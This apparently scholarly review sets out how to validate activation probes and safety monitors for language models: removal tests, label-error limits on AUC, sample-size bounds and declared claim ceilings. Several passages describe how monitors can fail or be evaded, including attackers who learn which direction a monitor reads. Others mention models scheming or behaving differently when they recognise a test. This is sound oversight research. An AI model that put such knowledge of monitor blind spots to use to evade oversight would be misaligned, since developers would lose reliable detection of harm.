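The other researcher argued that every safety probe should be tested by removal as well as steering. Across four model families, the directions for refusal and sycophancy all steered the models, but several failed the removal test. In Gemma 2, removing the refusal direction found by Δμ increased refusals by 3 points. After a correction for variation within the groups, removal reduced them by 17 points. So Δμ often steers well but isn't a safe default for every test. The researcher used the same data to choose the rule for when to apply the correction, and doubts that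 it will carry over to other behaviours.

### A perfect score without a warning

A monitor that is supposed to prevent harm has to raise its alarm before the model acts. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested three methods for this, each on a different model:

| Method | Encouraging result | Result as an early warning |
|---|---|---|
| A direction that separates a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B from its base version | AUC of 1.000 | Crossed its threshold in 0 of 143 audited contexts before the model's turn |
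| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B, read at the end of unsafe text placed in its reply | AUC of 0.999 for the subject area of the prompt | AUC of at most 0.801 for what the model did next |
| Directions for emotions in Gemma 3 27B, in a blackmail scenario | Readings that made sense as emotions | No difference between two versions of the scenario until their inputs differed |

The Qwen direction indicates which model is running. Such a signal can separate two models perfectly without changing when one of them is about to misbehave. The 143 contexts are hard to interpret without knowing how many preceded harm, but the direction also did not cross its threshold in any of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text that the researchers had started.

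The best Llama probe was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers trained the probes on one subject area and tested them on another, five of the six combinations showed no benefit. The probes had mostly learned to recognise the situation.

The Gemma result partly reflects the limit Gao described, since no probe could have told the two versions apart before their inputs differed. The steering result is stronger evidence against the claim that the directions were specific to emotions, because their advantage shrank when the researchers compared them with learned directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

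Even if the steering effect had been specific, it wouldn't have shown that these directions work as monitors. Steering shows what happens when a researcher pushes the activation along a direction. An early warning also requires the activation to move along that direction without steering, before harmful actions but not before harmless ones, and only a test on unsteered runs can show whether it does.

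### Whether a monitor needs causal evidence

One view is that a probe only needs to predict correctly under the conditions of use. A smoke alarm detects a by-product of fire. Smoke would fail the removal test, since clearing it from a room doesn't put the fire out, but people sensibly rely on smoke alarms because house fires produce smoke and the alarms are tested on it. A probe might likewise detect a harmless side effect of deception, and it could still satisfy Borsboom's causal condition, which requires only that deception affect the score.

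*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) gives an example of a score that is incomplete but still useful for predicting failures. The score guided a search for natural rewordings of 241 exam questions that would make a model fail. The model got 20.0% of the selected rewordings wrong, compared with 2.5% of those the score marked as low-risk. But the paper warns that the score isn't sufficient when someone deliberately changes a direction it leaves out. An attacker who learns what a monitor reads could try to do this.

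The smoke alarm comparison also depends on testers being able to light a fire. Developers who screen for requests about cyberattacks can collect real ones and measure how many the probe catches. But developers worried about uninstructed deception may have only instructed lies and model organisms to test on, so they need some reason to expect the results to carry over.

The opposing view is that a reading tied to the mechanism behind a behaviour should carry over better to new inputs, because it should work as long as the model uses that mechanism. The best evidence comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly on five kinds of task, then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency symbol in a question about prices.

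They first identified the steps the model used to solve each task. To check a step, they copied the relevant part of its activations from one question into a run on another, and saw whether the answer changed as it should. They could then train the same kind of probe either on these features or simply on the prompt's last token. The table gives AUCs on the altered questions:

| Task | Change | Probe on last token | Probe on features the model uses |
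|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a price is in a range | Currency format | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| Working out which person a sentence refers to | Language of the names | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| Recalling facts | Language | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Distracting text added | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction | Longer prompt | 0.830 | 0.828 |

The probe on features the model uses did clearly better under about half of the ten changes and about the same under the rest. On the exam questions the two probes had identical scores, because the last token was also where the researchers had located the relevant features.

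A second method did even better. It copied the features from a new question into several questions the model had already answered correctly, and checked whether the model responded as the known solution required. It was the best method for eight of the ten changes. On familiar price questions, the last-token probe had a higher AUC than this method, 0.955 against 0.907. After the change of currency, the probe's AUC was 0.627 and the second method's was 0.856. A developer who chose between them using familiar data would therefore have picked the one that did worse after the change.

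These results concern correct answers rather than deception or harm, and the method worked best where researchers already knew how the model solved the task. Nobody can specify the steps of deceiving a user as precisely as those of comparing a price with two limits. Causal tests can also produce false positives. *Criterion M6 — Construct Coverage*, an unsigned guide to such tests, warns that a flexible enough method of matching activations to a proposed mechanism can score almost perfectly on a random model. Huang and colleagues used a more restricted method, which reduces this risk.

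Predictive evidence is enough for a filter that runs on familiar traffic and is regularly checked against labelled samples. Causal evidence becomes more valuable when a developer can't test on real cases, or wants to claim that the probe reads what drives the behaviour. But it doesn't replace testing on new data. Huang and colleagues found that some features in early layers strongly affected the model's answers but poorly predicted whether those answers were right, probably because the model computes these features whether or not it answers correctly.

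## Stating in advance the most an instrument can show

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the claim, and developers may be tempted to choose the claim after seeing the results. They could still report a deception probe with an AUC of 0.98 when the probe turns out to recognise role-play prompts. A declared ceiling guards against this by stating the strongest claim an instrument's evidence can support, written down before anyone uses the result.

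Researchers use several names for related limits on what evidence can show. Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, use "claim ceiling" when deciding whether to release a new version of a document-search system. Gao uses "maximum claim" for the highest level a monitor's evidence reaches. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines an "evidential ceiling", which is a number rather than a statement. For probes and classifiers, the limits come from wrong labels, too few test cases, and untested conditions.

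### How label errors limit AUC

Suppose a share *a* of the examples labelled positive are really negative, and a share *b* of those labelled negative are really positive. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the instrument's scores within each true class. A perfect instrument scores every real positive above every real negative, but its measured AUC compares examples by their labels:

| Pair drawn | Chance of drawing it | Average points |
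|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 1 |
| Only the positive label wrong, so both are really negative | *a*(1 − *b*) | ½ |
| Only the negative label wrong, so both are really positive | (1 − *a*)*b* | ½ |
| Both labels wrong | *ab* | 0 |

Multiplying each chance by its points and adding the results gives

highest measured AUC = 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2

With 10% of positive labels and 4% of negative labels wrong, a perfect instrument would score 0.93. For an imperfect instrument, *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) gives a formula that it credits to earlier work on noisy labels:

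true AUC = (measured AUC − (*a* + *b*)/2) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

A measured AUC of 0.85 would then correspond to a true AUC of about 0.91. A measured AUC of 0.99 would correspond to 1.07, which is impossible, so one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The error estimates may be too high. If they come from rechecking 200 labels of each kind, the lower ends of the 95% intervals are about 6% and 2%. Those rates would raise the ceiling to 0.96, which is still below 0.99. Another explanation is that the instrument repeats the labeller's errors, which could happen if a model judge labelled both the training and the test data. A more benign explanation is that the wrong labels are all on borderline examples. A perfect instrument's score would then fall only when both labels in a pair were wrong, and could be as high as 1 − *ab*, or 0.996.

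To distinguish these explanations, the auditor can correct the labels in the rechecked sample and recalculate the AUC. The AUC will fall if the instrument reproduces the labeller's errors and will reach 1 if the instrument is perfect.

In one part of LIARS' BENCH, the checking model used by Cooney's team disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. If every disagreement were a label error unrelated to the scores, the formula would give even a perfect lie detector an AUC of only about 0.77. The checking model also makes mistakes, so the real maximum is probably higher.

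The shares *a* and *b* differ from the labeller's error rates on real positives and negatives, especially when positives are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a labeller misses 10% of those and marks 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. The labeller then marks 135 requests as harmful, of which 45 are harmless, so *a* is 33%. The highest possible measured AUC is about 0.83, even though the labeller got 94.5% of the requests right.

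Label errors make low false-positive rates harder to verify. If 1% of the requests labelled harmless are in fact harmful, a perfect monitor will flag them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. Auditors would have to read the flagged requests and check their labels before using that data to confirm a rate of 0.1%.

Some examples have no clearly correct label. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, use "soft labels", which give the probability that each example is positive, to estimate the best AUC any model could reach. Suppose half the prompts in a data set have a 90% chance of being labelled harmful, and the other half a 10% chance. Their formula gives a maximum AUC of 0.90, the same as the simpler formula with 10% errors on both sides. The soft-label method also works when the uncertainty varies from one prompt to the next, as it usually does. The paper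 also extends it to soft labels that are systematically too high or too low, provided they rank the examples in roughly the right order.

Auditors can also use the inputs to calculate the highest score a classifier could get. *SoK* (2026), a study of classifiers for encrypted network traffic, groups test examples that look identical in the information the classifier is supposed to use. The classifier has to give every example in a group the same answer, so groups with mixed labels limit its balanced accuracy. A score above that limit shows that the classifier is using other information. A monitor that reads only replies would be limited in the same way if some lies and honest replies had the same wording.

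### How sample size limits a clean result

A test with no failures can seem more reassuring than it should. If an instrument fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. A monitor that catches all 60 attacks in a test could still miss up to about 5% of similar attacks. The same arithmetic sets the 59-case minimum for an alarm threshold.

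Kaur applies it to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. If a model gives no harmful output on any of AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%.

The evidential ceiling measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000. The chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, the ratio of those two chances. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the higher one at 44% instead of 50%. No result from those prompts could be more reassuring, so this is the ceiling, and rescoring or reformatting the results can't raise it.

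The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harms. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result lowers the chance of the higher one from 50% to about 7%. The table shows how quickly the required number of prompts grows when the alternative is always half the listed rate:

| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal no harm | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
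|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur bases the standard on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, so a tenfold cut is not always right. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 9,204 at 1 in 1,000.

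Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure when harm is common. At a rate of 1 in 100, the higher-risk hypothesis predicts about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis, though less strongly than no failures would.

A test that better separates safe from unsafe models needs far fewer trials. Suppose a team of expert testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Achieving the same drop with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would also succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers send, because each prompt depends on the earlier replies.

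The same reasoning applies to a deception probe that raises no alarm on a new model. This result is informative only if developers know how often the probe raises alarms on models that deceive and on models that don't. Kaur calls for a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability under test. For deception, the nearest equivalents are model organisms, and many probes do badly on them.

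Similar test cases also carry less information than independent ones. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases in each group of similar cases and ρ is the correlation within groups. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would carry as much information as about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound would roughly double to 1.1%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends using a statistical model of the grouping to calculate the published bound.

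### How the test conditions limit a claim

Even 100,000 trials without a failure set no limit on failures under other conditions. Kaur points out that a harm could be confined to requests that are almost absent from the test but common in use, so applying the result to deployment requires a reason to think the test requests resemble those in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

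A declaration should therefore name the model version, the sources and languages of the test data, and the intended use. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends matching the held-out data to the claim. A claim about new prompt templates requires holding out whole templates, and a claim about future use requires data from a later period. It also recommends identifying who could observe the outcome. For example, if nobody reviews the requests a monitor passes, a developer can't yet claim that it catches 90% of attacks in live use.

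A model may behave differently during a test than in use. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points more often outside tests, the real rate is 25%. The test would still support the claim that the model can scheme, but not the claim that it does so less than 10% of the time.

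Tests on ordinary data also do not cover people or models that adapt their behaviour to get past the monitor.

### Gao's three levels and eight fields

Gao turns these limits into three levels. The lowest, "representation accessibility", requires a probe fixed in advance to rank new examples well, which shows that information about the target can be decoded from the activations. The next, "restricted predictive value", also requires the activations to improve on a stated baseline that had the same information at the same time, with a confidence interval for the improvement that lies above zero. The highest, "alarm-policy validity", requires a threshold set on separate data, an acceptable false-positive rate, enough detections, and enough test cases to measure both.

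The strongest claim a monitor can support is the highest level for which it has passed every test, including those for all lower levels. If evidence for a level is missing, the claim stays at the level below. Whether an intervention prevents harm is judged separately, because a valid alarm doesn't show that acting on it helps.

Gao requires the developer to fix eight fields beforehand. The last column fills them in for an invented probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks:

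| Field | What the developer fixes | Entry for the invented probe |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score is supposed to indicate | A request for help with a cyberattack, as defined in a written policy |
| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see | The system prompt and the user's request |
| Identity | What must not appear in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets | A request or any rewording of it |
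| Timing | When the probe is read | Before the reply starts |
| Unit | What can raise one alarm | One request |
| Comparator | The baseline and its resources | A word-count classifier and a small text classifier, trained on the same requests |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the threshold | 1,500 harmless requests from different users; at most 1% false positives, with 95% confidence |
| Cost | Computing, review and mistaken interventions | Up to 100 false alarms per 10,000 harmless requests, or about eight hours of review |

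The identity field matters because duplicates are easy to miss. In the refusal data that Gao used, 207 of the 969 requests in the official test set also appeared in the training set. On the other 762, the combined monitor still caught 8.3 percentage points more refusals than the text monitor at the 5% limit, so duplicates did not explain its advantage.

The monitors for high-stakes requests and for refusals reached restricted predictive value. Both outperformed their text baselines but missed Gao's detection target, and Gao had not set the required number of test cases in advance. The monitors on AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench reached only representation accessibility. On ST-WebAgentBench, adding activations raised the AUC by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.06, so the gain could have been due to chance.

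Gao declared in advance how many harmful cases the AgentDojo test needed. The test ended two short, and Gao reported that it had too few cases rather than adding more after seeing the results.

### A declaration for the invented probe

The developer of the invented probe has set aside 300 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests for a final test. All are single requests in English to version 2 of the model, from sources not used in training. Before opening the test set, the developer writes down which result would justify which claim:

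| Result on the final test | Strongest claim allowed |
|---|---|
| A clear gain over both baselines, at least 224 harmful requests caught, and at most 20 harmless ones flagged | On requests like these, the alarm catches at least 70% of harmful requests and flags at most 1% of harmless ones |
| A clear gain over both baselines, but a missed target for the alarm | The probe improves on these two text classifiers for requests like these |
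| Good ranking, but no clear gain | The activations contain information that separates these requests |

The counts are stricter than 70% and 1% because they allow for chance. Catching 224 of 300 puts the 95% lower bound on the true-positive rate at about 70%, and flagging 20 of 3,000 puts the upper bound on the false-positive rate just below 1%.

The developer also sets a ceiling for the AUC in advance. A second review suggests that 2% of the harmful labels and almost none of the harmless ones are wrong, which puts the ceiling at 0.99. If the score is higher, the developer will check the labels again rather than announce the result.

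Whatever the result, the declaration rules out several claims:

- The probe measures harmful intent. Nobody has compared it with other measures of intent or tested it against rival concepts.
- The model uses what the probe reads. Nobody has removed the probe's direction and measured the effect.
- The probe works in other languages, in long conversations or on version 3 of the model.
- A day without alarms is a day without attacks. The probe may miss up to 30% of them even if it meets its target.

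The declaration should also specify when it expires. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, ties each piece of evidence to the versions of the model, prompts and other components that produced it. A major change to a component that the evidence critically depends on invalidates it, while a small change calls for a new test or a review.

### What developers disclose

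Published safety claims rarely come with this much detail. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and found that a reader could check 21% of them, or about 13, using only the information released with each claim. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions, and a lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test. Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, and 61 claims are too few for a precise estimate.

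A larger audit had similar results. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (the documents developers publish with their models) and 24 reports from HELM, an evaluation project. Mahule found that 38.1% of all claims were well supported, but only 26.3% of safety claims were. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Chaudhury's, because a claim can have good support that an outsider can't check.

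Kaur searched nine documents from leading developers for the numbers needed to calculate an upper bound, and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful cases and cases tested. That result, from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, was four prompts out of 328, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and counted prompts rather than responses, so readers can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

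These audits cover safety claims in general, so their percentages are not estimates of how well developers document probes and classifiers. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss system cards, the longer safety reports that accompany major models. They argue that the cards report observed behaviour and conclusions about safety, but rarely explain how one leads to the other well enough for a reader to tell which claims hold up.

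They cite 2026 figures that show why validation details matter. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, the model said it might be in a test. In separate work, Anthropic used an interpretability method to look for signs of the same recognition in a model's internal representations, and found them in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of real conversations.

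A reader can't interpret the 26% without the method's error rates on coding problems. If the method caught every real case but also flagged 10% of the others, the true share would be about 18%. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rare there, but error rates often change between sources, so the same may not hold for coding problems. A system card that reports such a reading should include the detection and false-positive rates on similar text, the number of labelled cases used to estimate them, and how the threshold was set.

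### Objections to declared ceilings

One objection is that developers can game limits they set for themselves, because they choose the target, the baseline and the pass mark and can make all three easy. A badly chosen baseline alone can create a large apparent gain, as it did for the probe that predicts leaks by AI agents. Developers can also misuse the label-error formula. If they claim that 15% of the positive labels and 15% of the negative labels are wrong, they can present an AUC of 0.85 as perfect.

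A developer who fixes the limits before testing could still run several tests and publish only the best result. Krueger and colleagues respond by keeping a permanent log of all tests, including failed and abandoned ones, and Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold secret test sets. Srivastava grades evidence by who produced it, from the team that built the system to an outside party with no commercial interest in the result. If a failure could cause severe or irreversible harm, the builders' evidence is not enough, and the person who approves the system can't be its evaluator or business owner.

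These measures make a test harder to game, but they don't fix a bad one. Srivastava concedes that the rules "check a record, not the world", so a system can satisfy all of them and still be unsafe. Srivastava also acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the method improves decisions. A written declaration at least gives critics something specific to dispute, such as the choice of baseline or the estimate of label errors.

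The opposite objection is that strict rules will discard useful monitors. Krueger and colleagues deliberately favor refusing a good system over releasing a bad one, though they accept that mistaken refusals matter. That preference makes sense for a company replacing a search system that already works, but less sense for an operator with no monitor.

A ceiling on what a monitor can show limits what a developer may claim about it, but the operator can decide separately whether to use it. Srivastava keeps test results, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to deploy in separate records, and allows restricted use while evidence is incomplete. Gao notes that a probe that takes little compute can be useful in a cascade even if the activations it reads add nothing to what a text monitor could predict. An operator can use the probe that way without claiming that its alarms are valid on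 their own.

Missing a target because of a small sample is also different from failing. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* requires that an inconclusive result count neither for nor against the instrument. Gao's web-browsing monitor, for example, had too few calibration cases for any threshold. The developer of such a monitor should collect more cases before deciding whether to abandon it.
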